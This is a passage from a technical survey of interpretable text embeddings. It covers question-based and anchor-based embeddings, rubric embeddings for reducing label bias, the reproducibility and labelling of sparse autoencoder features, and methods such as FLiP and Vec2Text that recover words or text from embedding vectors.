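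A search benchmark measures whether relevant documents rank highly, not whether the features represent the whole corpus fairly, especially its rare parts. Training an SAE on the corpus itself does little to make it learn a rare concept, because a feature that helps with one document in a million barely lowers the average error. A dictionary trained on other data may already contain the concept, as Goodfire's did for Croatian. Planting texts at a rate of one in 100,000 in a corpus of several million would directly test whether the features capture rare concepts. By the estimate above, the reader would cost only a few hundred dollars.

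## Can embeddings be built with readable dimensions from the start?

Researchers can build an embedding with readable dimensions by writing a list of yes/no questions and having a language model answer them for every document. The answers become the document's embedding, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so anyone can look up what the 412th number means by reading the 412th question. With a sparse autoencoder, by contrast, someone has to name the features after the autoencoder finds them.

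In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (2024), Benara, Singh and colleagues introduced these embeddings to predict the brain activity of people listening to stories. They had GPT-4 write 674 questions, such as whether a sentence describes a physical action. Together, the answers to 29 of these questions predicted the activity slightly better than an established set of 985 readable features based on word statistics.

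### From answers to similarity

Suppose text A is "A trial found that daily walks lower blood pressure" and text B is "Eat less salt if your blood pressure is high".

| Question | Text A | Text B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is it about health? | 1 | 1 |
| Does it mention blood pressure? | 1 | 1 |
| Does it report research? | 1 | 0 |
| Does it mention food? | 0 | 1 |
| Does it give advice? | 0 | 1 |

For vectors of zeros and ones, cosine similarity is the number of shared yeses divided by the square root of the product of the two texts' total yeses. Here it is 2/√(3 × 4) = 0.58. The table shows the two shared yeses that produce this similarity and the three answers that differ.

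The score also depends on which questions are on the list. Adding "Is it about the circulation?", with a yes for both texts, raises the similarity to 3/√(4 × 5) = 0.67. Near-duplicate questions therefore give a topic extra weight.

### Finding questions that separate texts

A language model asked only to suggest questions often writes generic ones, many of which get a yes for a lot of texts. *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by having the model contrast groups of texts. The researchers used ordinary embeddings to group 6.8 million texts into 5,000 clusters. For each cluster, a language model saw 6 texts from inside it, 18 from neighbouring clusters and 18 from elsewhere, and wrote ten questions that get a yes only for the first group. For example, a question about echolocation separates whales and dolphins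 from sharks and giraffes, while "Does it live in water?" is too broad because it also gets a yes for sharks.

The language model then answered each question for five new texts from the cluster and five from outside it. A question's quality is the share of yes answers inside the cluster minus the share outside, so five yeses inside and one outside give 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Sun and colleagues kept up to four of the best questions per cluster and dropped near-duplicates, which left 9,614 questions.

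Embeddings built from these questions matched human ratings of similarity much better than those built from questions in Benara and colleagues' style (77.6 compared with 65.2 out of 100). They were also easier to read, because the average pair of texts had 449 yes answers in common instead of 1,467, though few people would read 449 questions to find out why two sentences are similar.

### Three billion answers

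Benara and colleagues used a separate model call for each question. A million documents and 3,000 questions would require three billion calls, or 150 million with 20 questions in each prompt. At the 2024 prices that Sun and colleagues used for GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, the 150 million calls would cost about $8,300. A billion documents would cost about $8.3 million.

Sun and colleagues therefore used the language model to answer each question for only 1,000 texts, then trained a small classifier to predict its answers from the texts' ordinary embeddings. They estimated that answering 10,000 questions about the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO would cost $41 this way, compared with $244,551 with the language model. If a corpus already has suitable embeddings, only the classifiers need to run. For 3,000 questions, the classifiers take about 25 million multiplications per document, slightly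 more than the SAE encoder in the earlier estimate.

The substitute agreed with the language model on 96% of answers in a test, but a program that always answered no would have scored 88%, because the language model answered no that often. The classifiers found 97% of the yeses, but about a quarter of the yeses they gave were wrong.

This matters most for rare properties. The test results imply that the classifiers wrongly answered yes in about 4.5% of the cases where the answer was no. Suppose 10,000 documents in a million have some property. At the same error rates, the classifiers would find 9,700 of them but also flag about 45,000 others, so fewer than one in five flagged documents would have the property. The true share may be higher, since many of the test texts came from the question's own cluster or its neighbours, where mistakes are more likely. The language model could also recheck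 the flagged documents, which would take about 55,000 calls per question instead of a million.

The language model's answers can be wrong too. Benara and colleagues tested several models on 54 sets of texts with known answers. The models did worst on "Is the input about math research?" Their accuracy was close to chance because the non-math texts came from fields such as chemistry and also contained numbers and notation. A substitute trained on such answers will learn the same mistakes.

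How much these errors matter depends on the use. Benara and colleagues' substitute matched only 88.5% of the language model's answers, yet it predicted brain activity almost as well, because each prediction combined many answers. Errors matter more when counting the documents with one property, because the count depends on the answers to a single question.

Sun and colleagues' classifiers also take an ordinary embedding as input rather than the text. They are in effect thousands of probes, and cannot reliably answer a question about a detail that the embedding has lost.

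### A hierarchy of questions

In *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the amount of reading. They divided the same 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters, split each cluster into five, and repeated the split twice. They then used Sun and colleagues' method to produce a set of questions for each of the four levels.

| Level | Questions | Similarity | Clustering | Search |
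| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 213 | 66.9 | 26.3 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 861 | 74.3 | 32.6 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 3,462 | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| 4 | 13,914 | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| Ordinary embedding | – | 85.9 | 42.1 | 56.2 |

The scores are out of 100 and measure agreement with human similarity ratings, agreement with known categories, and how high relevant documents rank in search results. The last row is UAE-Large, the embedding model that supplies the classifiers' inputs. Level 3 nearly matches level 4 on the first two tasks with a quarter of the questions. Search scores are much worse at every level, and BM25, a standard keyword method, scores 43.2. Broad questions can place a passage in the right subject area but may not pick out the one passage that answers a query.

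To explain a similarity, a person has to read only the questions answered yes for both texts. The number of such questions rises steeply between levels 3 and 4, so Oda and colleagues consider level 3 the best compromise. They also link each specific question to a broader one, such as a question about fly species to one about insects. The software computes similarity from the specific questions but shows the reader the broader ones, each only once. This shortens the explanation without changing the scores.

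The shorter explanation can be less accurate. For many pairs of levels, a language model judged that a yes to the specific question implied a yes to the broader one in just over two thirds of cases. In an example from Oda and colleagues, four shared questions about a search query and a passage on low blood pressure are reduced to two. One of the four, about health or medical conditions, becomes a question about "physical or anatomical concepts", which would be wrong for a text about depression. The classifiers also answered yes to whether the query, "what level is blood pressure too low", was likely to be used in academic settings or coursework, and readable questions don't help much when the answers are this implausible. Both teams measured readability by counting questions, and Oda and colleagues acknowledge that people still need to evaluate the questions more fully.

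### Anchor texts instead of questions

Wang, Shen and Huang (2025), in *LDIR*, used no questions at all. Each coordinate in their embeddings is a text's similarity to a fixed example, called an anchor text:

coordinate j of text t = cosine(embedding of anchor j, embedding of t)

LDIR selects its anchors from the corpus by farthest point sampling, which repeatedly adds the text least similar to those already chosen. It needs only 200 to 500 anchors and no calls to a language model.

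In one example, a paper title about recognising names in text had a similarity of 0.76 to an anchor about extracting names and relations, and of 0.38 and 0.36 to two anchors about antennas. These values make sense, but the title's similarity of 0.53 to an anchor about detecting emotions in tutoring dialogues is harder to interpret, because it could reflect language, computing or academic style. Wang and colleagues accept that a similarity score is less direct than an answer to a question.

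In return, LDIR performs better. With 500 anchors and UAE-Large, it scored 82.8 for similarity, 38.7 for clustering and 46.7 for search on the same tests. To make the vectors easier to read, Wang and colleagues also set each text's 25 highest values to 1 and the rest to 0. The average pair of texts then had only 14 anchors in common, but the similarity score dropped to 75.9, below Sun and colleagues' 77.6. Much of LDIR's advantage therefore comes from small differences between values, which people find hard to interpret.

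LDIR also adds no information to the original embedding. When embeddings have length one, each coordinate is a dot product with an anchor's embedding, so LDIR measures the original embedding along 500 chosen directions. This takes little compute even for a billion documents, but LDIR keeps any bias in the embedding model and can't recover information the model missed.

### What a fixed list leaves out

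A fixed list of questions cannot reveal a property that nobody asked about. An SAE helped find the sentence "I hope it is correct" in Tulu-3's training data, although nobody was looking for it. With question-based embeddings, two answers that differ only in that sentence would probably get the same vector unless the list included a question about closing remarks or hope.

Generating questions from clusters only partly solves this, since a small group without its own cluster is unlikely to get its own question. Opitz and colleagues suggest that question-based embeddings perform worse than ordinary ones because it is hard to find a set of questions that works across different kinds of text. Benara and colleagues propose writing new questions about the inputs that a model predicts worst. That works when there is something to predict, such as brain activity, but a person exploring a corpus has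 no prediction errors to guide the choice of new questions.

### Rubrics and biased labels

Sometimes the aim is to leave information out. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as correct. They then biased the scores by raising men's and lowering women's by random amounts, whose average they varied from 0 to 2.5 points.

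They embedded the applicants' CVs, essays, letters and transcripts with an OpenAI model and trained a regression to predict the biased scores. Although the regression had no explicit field for gender, the share of women among the top 20% of applicants fell almost to zero as b rose to 2.5. The average original score of the top 20% also fell, because less qualified men replaced more qualified women.

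The regression reproduced the bias because gender can be predicted from the embeddings. If an embedding implies a probability π that the applicant is a man, the best prediction of the biased score includes an adjustment of πb − (1 − π)b = b(2π − 1). An applicant who is 95% likely to be a man gains 0.9b, and one who is 5% likely to be a man loses 0.9b. If the embedding contained no information about gender, everyone would get the same adjustment.

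To measure the effect, Isley and colleagues made a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns and similar cues. The gap between the predictions for the two versions should be

gap = gap without added bias + 2b × (average π for male versions − average π for female versions)

The difference in parentheses was 0.91 for the OpenAI embeddings, so at b = 2.5 the added bias should shift the gap by about 4.6 points in men's favour. The measured gaps broadly followed the formula.

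A probe predicted gender from the OpenAI embeddings with an AUC of 99.6%. AUC is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman, so guessing gives 50%. For a second embedding model, mxbai-embed-large-v1, the AUC was 98.2%. Replacing names, pronouns and other gender cues in the applications with neutral ones before embedding lowered the OpenAI model's AUC only to 81.3%.

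As an alternative, Isley and colleagues worked with the admissions staff to define a rubric of 396 measures, including grades in particular subjects, work experience and the strength of recommendations. Language models extracted these measures from the applications. The AUC for predicting gender fell to 61.7%, and models trained on the rubric gave almost the same predictions for the male and female versions at every level of bias. These models also selected groups with higher original scores. When the researchers combined the rubric with ordinary embeddings, the bias came back.

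The gap is near zero partly because changing a name or pronoun should not change a calculus grade, and the test kept all transcript measures fixed. The original scores of the selected applicants are stronger evidence, although they come from a single programme. In another experiment, the researchers biased the scores towards economics, business and engineering majors, most of whom were men. The rubric records applicants' majors, so the models using it learned this bias, and when the bias was strong they selected weaker groups than models using ordinary embeddings. A rubric can therefore block only biases that depend on information it leaves out.

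### Images and sound

All the question-based embeddings described above work on text. Even *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Enhance and Explain Brain Encoding Performance* (2025), a study of speech models, applies its questions to the text of the spoken sentences rather than the sound. The closest equivalent for images is the concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts human-defined properties and then bases its decision on them. Such a model usually serves one classification task and is not meant to describe a whole collection.

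A language model that accepts images could answer yes/no questions about each picture, but this would take a great many calls. Classifiers that use only the embeddings would need less compute but would miss a lot. *Generative Embedding Benchmark* (2026) tested how well a model could answer questions about an image from its embedding alone. The best score was 33.2, compared with 84.3 for a model that received the much more detailed original image tokens. The best scores by type of image were 62.7 for natural images, 23.7 for text in scenes and 15.2 for documents. Classifiers might therefore manage "Is there a dog?" but do poorly on "Does the sign mention a price?"

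Anchors are easier to extend to images. If the anchors are captioned pictures, an image model can compare a new picture with the anchor pictures, while a text model compares a new sentence with their captions. The new picture and sentence then have coordinates based on the same anchors, even though the models were trained separately. Norelli and colleagues used this idea to classify images in 2023. But separately trained image and text models agree on few close neighbours in large collections, so these coordinates are probably better for broad categories than for fine distinctions.

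## How reliable and complete are the extracted features?

Unlike a fixed list of questions, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find properties that nobody thought to ask about. But its features come from a randomly initialized training run, and a language model labels them from a few examples. Before relying on the features, an analyst needs to know whether a second run would find the same ones, whether the labels are right, and what the SAE missed. Most of the evidence comes from SAEs trained on the vectors that language models compute for each token, so the results are only a rough guide to SAEs trained on finished embeddings.

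### Does a second run find the same features?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. Features have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one run may correspond to feature 9,041 in another. They therefore matched features with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in the first SAE with a different one in the second to maximise the pairs' average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

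By this rule, two SAEs with 131,072 features each, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their features. Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a typical run's features had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap fell as the dictionary or the number of active features grew, and rose with longer training.

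Many of the unmatched features still had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 on an accuracy test. The feature paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and a vague label about word fragments. Someone studying legal documents could therefore get a feature for these citations from one run but not from the next.

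Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the stability of each feature separately. They trained 96 SAEs on the language model GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time. They then took one run and estimated the chance that feature i reappears:

p̂ᵢ = (number of other runs with a feature whose cosine with feature i is at least 0.7) / 95

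Each feature's score is the fraction of the other 95 runs in which it has a match. The average was about 0.75, but relatively few features scored near the middle of the range. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These results look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the dictionary is smaller and the matching rule compares only decoder directions.

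The unstable features were less important on average. They activated on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and often responded to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% of the stable features' labels. The researchers deleted four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to allow for their lower activity, and deleting the unstable ones still worsened the SAE's reconstructions much less. The unstable share fell with more training but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

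Although the unstable features rarely reappeared individually, together they covered much the same part of the space in every run. For example, if several related concepts lie in a plane, one SAE might learn directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another might learn directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each feature is then 60 degrees from its nearest counterparts, a cosine of 0.5, so none match. But both SAEs can represent the same vectors. To rebuild a vector at 60 degrees, the first adds its features at 0 and 120 degrees, while the second uses only its feature at 60 degrees.

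Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in one plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. This does not prove that every unstable feature in a real model has the same cause. But when related features are unstable for this reason, their total activity should be more repeatable than that of any one of them.

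The researchers also built a more stable dictionary. They pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear, and trained the result briefly. It rebuilt the vectors almost as well as an ordinary SAE, and its average label score was slightly higher (0.85 versus 0.82). The extra runs should be practical for a corpus of embeddings, since Clavié and colleagues trained each SAE in under two hours on one chip. However, rarely active features are less likely to reappear, so this filter may remove some rare topics along with the spelling patterns.

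### The dispute over archetypal SAEs

In 2025, Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs to reduce instability. Each feature's direction must be a weighted average of representative data points, or archetypes, which are usually the cluster centres from k-means. A relaxed version allows small departures from this constraint. They reported that different runs produced much more similar dictionaries.

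*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) attributes this result to the starting point. Every archetypal run began with the same cluster centres, so the dictionaries were identical before training, while the ordinary SAEs began with different random directions. To separate the effect of the starting point from that of the archetypal method, Brzozowski and Chung also started an ordinary SAE from the same cluster centres. The table shows the average cosine distance between matched features in two runs, where 0 means identical dictionaries.

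| SAE | Image vectors | Language-model vectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

When runs shared an initialization, the ordinary SAE was more stable than the archetypal one. Brzozowski and Chung also trained both kinds from random initializations and measured the distance from each feature to its nearest counterpart in the other run. After 50 million tokens, this distance had fallen to about 0.17 for ordinary SAEs but only to about 0.35 for archetypal ones, so the archetypal constraint slowed the runs' convergence toward each other.

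Brzozowski and Chung tested only photographs of rabbits and one layer of a small language model, and they have proposed a rival method. But their main objection is sound, because runs that start with the same dictionary cannot show that different starts lead to the same features. A shared start is still useful in practice. Like a fixed random seed for UMAP, it gives an analyst similar features each time, though it doesn't make them more likely to be right.

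They also found that an average vector far from zero distorts the measurement, because all the cluster centres then point partly in its direction and look alike. Their average cosine was 0.36 for the language-model vectors and 0.30 for the image vectors, and it dropped to about 0 after the researchers subtracted the average vector. Anyone comparing dictionaries trained on stored embeddings should do the same.

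Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs depended more on the random start than an older type of SAE that penalises activity. Gerasimov and colleagues agree, although the older type reconstructed their vectors less accurately. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in the settings they selected, as Brzozowski and Chung point out. Different numbers of dead features may explain part of the disagreement.

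Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, suggest a different remedy. Ordinary training lets a feature's encoder direction e and its decoder direction d drift apart. Aligned training forces their dot product to equal 1, so that an input of exactly d gets a score of 1, leaving aside the offsets. To do this, it adjusts a free vector a and computes

e = a + d(1 − a·d) / ‖d‖²

If d = (1, 0) and a = (0.4, 0.3), then e = (0.4, 0.3) + 0.6 × (1, 0) = (1, 0.3), and e·d = 1. This change kept runs with different seeds closer together throughout training. In dictionaries of 4,096 features, it also cut the share of dead features from about 20% to nearly zero. Brzozowski and Chung tested it on two language models, not on embeddings of documents or images.

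### How do researchers score a label?

A label describes which inputs should activate a feature, so researchers test it by having a language model use it to predict the feature's activations. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, compared several such tests. In simulation, the model predicts the feature's strength on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. In detection, it predicts only whether a whole passage activates the feature, much as in O'Neill and colleagues' test. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some words marked and predicts whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature.

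| Test | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |

The costs are for 100 passages per feature with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The last column comes from a small study in which people rated how well 81 labels matched the passages that activated the features.

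Writing the labels costs even less, about $200 per million features. The research group EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with a Llama model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At Paulo and colleagues' prices, a dictionary of 131,072 features would cost $26 to label and $770 to score by detection. Cost is therefore no longer the main obstacle to labelling a dictionary, and most of the budget should go to checking the labels.

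A feature's label can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", for which "the word stop" is too broad and "stop after don't" is too narrow. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the examples that activate a feature most strongly tend to miss its weaker uses, while labels written from the full range of examples can be too vague.

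The usual tests are poor at detecting labels that are too broad because they compare active passages with random ones. Suppose a feature activates on the 0.01% of documents that are about picking wild mushrooms, but its label is "cooking", and 1% of the corpus is about cooking. In a detection test with equal numbers of active and random documents, this label would be right for all of the active documents and 99% of the random ones, an accuracy of 99.5%, even though it describes a hundred times as many documents as the feature activates on. A harder test would use near misses, such as documents that activate features with similar directions. EleutherAI tried this but had not yet dealt fully with features that activate together.

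In another check, a language model writes new texts that fit a feature's label, and the researcher tests whether they activate the feature. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes this as a complement to the standard tests. When EleutherAI asked for ten sentences per label, the sentences for a significant fraction of the labels did not activate the feature. The labels may have left out necessary context, or the model may have written poor examples.

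### Scores that change with the sample

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether a label score is a lasting property of a feature. They scored roughly 250 features from each of two language models repeatedly, changing the random examples, the source of the text, the model that wrote the labels, or the wording. They then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from consistent differences between features. A value of 1 means that each feature always gets the same score, and a value near 0 means that the scores say almost nothing about which features have better labels.

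When only the random examples changed, the value for detection was 0.18 for one model and 0.07 for the other, and the value for simulation was about 0 for both. The ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. This problem was not visible in the averages. For one model, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text.

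Rewording a label had little effect on detection scores, so the choice of examples matters much more than the phrasing. The type of SAE mattered very little, which makes it risky to compare SAEs by label scores from different papers. An average score may be enough to describe a dictionary, but an analyst who relies on one feature should test its label several times with new examples. The passages in this study were only 32 tokens long, and scores for whole documents might vary less.

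*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) labels a feature by translating its decoder direction directly into words, without using examples. This could help with features that rarely activate, but the labels still need checking. *DECODE* (2026) points out that no correct label exists to compare them with, and that different tests can give conflicting results for the same label.

### Comparisons with random features

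A high label score does not show that an SAE has learned much. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with deliberately restricted ones. In the most successful restricted version, each decoder direction began at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Its labels scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs and 0.5 for guessing. This version was also nearly as good as ordinary SAEs at picking out known concepts with a single feature (0.69 compared with 0.72) and marginally better at editing facts in a language model (0.73 compared with 0.72).

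Training can still change a feature a great deal in this restricted version. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any target, while a random direction in the model's 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of only 0.02 with a given target.

The stricter versions did worse. When the researchers fixed the encoder at random values, so that training could not change which inputs a feature responded to most, only about 30% of the features had label scores above 0.7. With a fixed random decoder, the SAE explained 58% of the variation in the vectors instead of 85%. Ordinary training therefore helps, but its average label score barely differs from that of a heavily restricted alternative.

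Gerasimov and colleagues used a different control, training SAEs on an untrained copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Some features still got high label scores, because even a random network responds differently to different words. But few of them reappeared in other runs, while many features of the trained GPT-2 did. Checking repeatability can therefore expose a failure that label scores don't detect.

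### Why does a rare concept get no feature?

An SAE learns by reducing its average squared error. If a concept occurs in a fraction p of the documents, and a feature for it would reduce the error on each of those documents by g, the feature lowers the average error by p × g. The dictionary has limited space, and training tends to fill it with the features for which p × g is largest.

Suppose 100 documents in a corpus of 100 million mention a rare disease, and a feature for it would reduce the squared error of each by 0.1. The average error across the corpus would fall by 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷. That space could instead be used to split a common feature, active in 1% of documents, into two more specific ones. If the split reduced the error by only 0.0001 in each of those documents, the average would fall by 10⁻⁶, or ten times as much. The disease would have to appear in 1,000 documents for its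 feature to match that reduction. Under the TopK rule, the disease feature must also be among the k strongest in a document to be used there.

In many collections, a concept's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank. If a dictionary of m features covered the m most common concepts, the rarest of them would have a frequency proportional to 1/m. Measurements published in 2024 for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet fit this pattern. A concept had about an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below 1/m, where m counts only the features in use. A dictionary of 34 million features had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all.

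If the same rule held for documents, a corpus of 100 million would need roughly this many examples of a concept:

| Features in use | Frequency for an even chance | Documents out of 100 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16,384 | 0.0061% | 6,100 |
| 131,072 | 0.00076% | 760 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 100 |

These figures may be optimistic. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known concepts, whose frequencies ranged from 0.0003% to 6.3%. The dictionaries had 3,200 features, enough for one per concept, and explained 71% of the variation. But the TopK SAE recovered only 43% of the concepts, and three other types of SAE recovered 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered concepts were among the most common. When every concept was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so the uneven frequencies caused it to miss concepts in the first test.

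If each SAE recovered concepts strictly in order of frequency, the cut-off would be about 0.09% for TopK and about 3% for the other types, compared with 0.03% under the 1/m rule. At the same ratios, a dictionary of 131,072 features would need about 2,200 documents per concept with TopK and about 70,000 with the others. These are rough estimates because real concepts occur together and vary in strength, but they show that a dictionary can explain most of the variation and still miss most of the concepts.

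Song and colleagues saw a similar pattern in artificial data with about 40,000 common concepts and a long tail of much rarer ones. Almost all the features went to the most common groups. In their largest dictionary, features that activated more often were more likely to reappear in another run.

Features extracted from image embeddings have the same weakness. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched such features with properties that people had marked in photographs. For one rare property, purple underparts on a bird, none of the four images retrieved with the matching features showed it. Larger dictionaries got higher matching scores even before training because they offered more features to choose from, so the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

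### Can a larger dictionary fill the gaps?

Larger dictionaries are less repeatable, and some of their extra features divide common topics more finely. These are bigger problems than computing power, since one chip could compute a million features for 100 million existing embeddings in about six minutes, plus the time to read the embeddings.

Rarely active features are also harder to label. One that activates on 100 documents in 100 million would typically activate only once in a random sample of a million. When Paulo and colleagues ran a dictionary of 131,072 features on a sample of 10 million tokens, 30% of the features activated at most 200 times, including 15% that never activated. With longer passages, closer to those used in training, only 5% never activated. Finding enough examples of the rarest features requires running the SAE over the whole corpus, which is practical when the embeddings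 already exist.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes training SAEs on a single domain to better represent its rare concepts. If an analyst first selects a million medical documents that include all 100 about the rare disease, the disease's frequency rises from 0.0001% to 0.01%. By the 1/m rule, even a dictionary of 16,384 features would then have a better than even chance of including a feature for the disease, but the analyst has to know roughly which documents to select.

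The embeddings may contain information that no extracted feature represents. The 100 documents would still activate features for medicine, genetics or hospitals, and a probe trained on known examples might separate them from the rest. A probe or a direct question is usually the better choice when the analyst can already name the concept.

### When is a useful dictionary enough?

Paulo and Belrose recommend treating SAE features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what a model uses. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) similarly defends SAEs for finding unknown concepts, but describes them as less suited to acting on known ones.

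This defence works when something other than the SAE can check the result. Jiang and colleagues needed only one run to notice "I hope it is correct" in Tulu-3's training data. They then confirmed that the model had this habit by giving it new prompts, so it would not have mattered if a second run had missed the sentence. The same is true of search, because people can judge whether the documents are relevant. For exploration, differences between runs can even help, because each run may suggest ideas that the others miss.

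Counting documents needs more care, because the number that activate a feature depends on the dictionary and includes some that activate it by mistake. To estimate how many documents are about galaxies, an analyst should check random samples of both the documents that activate the galaxy feature and those that don't. To follow a topic over several years, the analyst should apply the same SAE to every year, since retraining it each time could change the features even if the documents stayed the same.

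Even a useful decomposition may lack features for rare kinds of document, so a missing feature does not show that the corpus contains no documents of that kind. A useful decomposition supports claims about how a model organises its knowledge only if its features, or groups of features, recur when training starts from different random weights.

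## What can be recovered from a single vector?

A sparse autoencoder describes a vector through features that someone still has to label. Other methods produce words directly from the vector. Some list the words the original text probably contained, some reconstruct the whole text, and others label the vector with its nearest neighbours in a reference collection.

### Reading words out of a sentence embedding

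Kesiraju, Yusuf and colleagues (2026), in *FLiP*, trained a simple model to list the words of a sentence from its embedding. For an embedding t, FLiP gives each word w in a vocabulary of 100,000 a score:

score(w) = b_w + a_w · (Bt)

The matrix B, shared by all words, reduces the embedding to 512 numbers. Each word's score is the sum of these numbers, weighted by the word's own 512 weights a_w, plus a number b_w that mostly reflects how common the word is. The model turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. It is log-linear because the logarithm of each probability is a linear function of the embedding, apart from a term that is the same for every word. Training raises the probabilities of the words that each sentence contains.

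Kesiraju and colleagues mainly tested FLiP on SONAR, an embedding model that maps text in 200 languages and speech in 37 into one space. For a sentence of ten words, they took the ten highest-scoring words and counted how many were right. The average was 77% for English text. A version with one large matrix in place of B and the word weights reached only 59%, although it could represent the same functions. The researchers think splitting the matrix helps by implicitly constraining what the model learns.

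Common words can crowd out informative ones. One test sentence was about a person called Eisen, who was born in Brooklyn, New York, and raised on Staten Island. The top five words were "brooklyn", "born", "raised", "was" and "in". New York and Staten Island came lower in the top ten. Suppose "was" has b = 5 and a match of 0 with the embedding, while "staten" has b = −4 and a match of 8. Adding b to the match gives "was" a score of 5 and "staten" a score of 4, so "was" ranks higher. Without b, the scores are 0 and 8, and "staten" ranks higher. Leaving out b recovered more names in the tests.

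SONAR encodes the words of spoken and written sentences in much the same way. When FLiP was trained only on English text embeddings, its accuracy was 75.7% on text and 73.5% on speech. The gap was also small in German (2.4 points) and French (3.4 points).

Differences between languages were much larger. The table shows accuracy after training on translated sentence pairs. For a Tamil sentence, the English words come from its English translation.

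| Language of the sentence | Accuracy in English words | Accuracy in its own words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German | 55.0% | 54.1% |
| Hindi | 56.7% | 55.5% |
| Bengali | 54.1% | 37.0% |
| Tamil | 48.7% | 19.5% |

English sentences scored 67% to 74% in English words with the same models. Kesiraju and colleagues conclude that SONAR favours English. But Tamil's many word forms may explain part of the Tamil result, since FLiP has to find the exact form.

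On English and German text, FLiP recovered 69% of the English words from SONAR embeddings, 61% from Google's Gemini embeddings and 60% from LaBSE (a text-only model for 109 languages). SONAR's higher score may be partly because its vectors had 1,024 numbers, while the others had 768. FLiP also recovered about twice as many words and phrases as SpLiCE, a method that rebuilds an embedding from a few concept vectors (61% compared with 30%). But this comparison favours FLiP, because it was trained to recover words from the same speech collection used in the test.

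A list of words leaves out their order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" give FLiP the same words to learn, even if their embeddings differ.

### Reconstructing the whole text

A model can recover word order as well by proposing a text, embedding it, comparing the result with the target vector and revising the text. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) introduced this method, called Vec2Text, in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. One network makes the first guess from the vector alone. Another receives the guess, its embedding, the target vector and the difference between the two vectors, and writes a better guess. The software can repeat this correction many times, keeping several candidates at each step.

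The first guess was never exactly right for 32-token passages embedded with GTR-base, an open text model. After 50 revisions, 40.6% were exactly right, and keeping several candidates raised this to 92%. Longer texts were much harder:

| Embedding model | Average length | Recovered exactly | Word overlap (out of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTR-base | 32 tokens | 92.0% | 99 |
| OpenAI ada-002 | 32 tokens | 60.9% | 96 |
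| OpenAI ada-002 | 81 tokens | 8.0% | 84 |

These tests used the same kinds of text as the training data. On other collections, word overlap ranged from 99 for questions of about 16 tokens to 52 for news articles cut to 128 tokens. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis and Langerak, 2025) replicated the main results and confirmed that the method is sensitive to text length.

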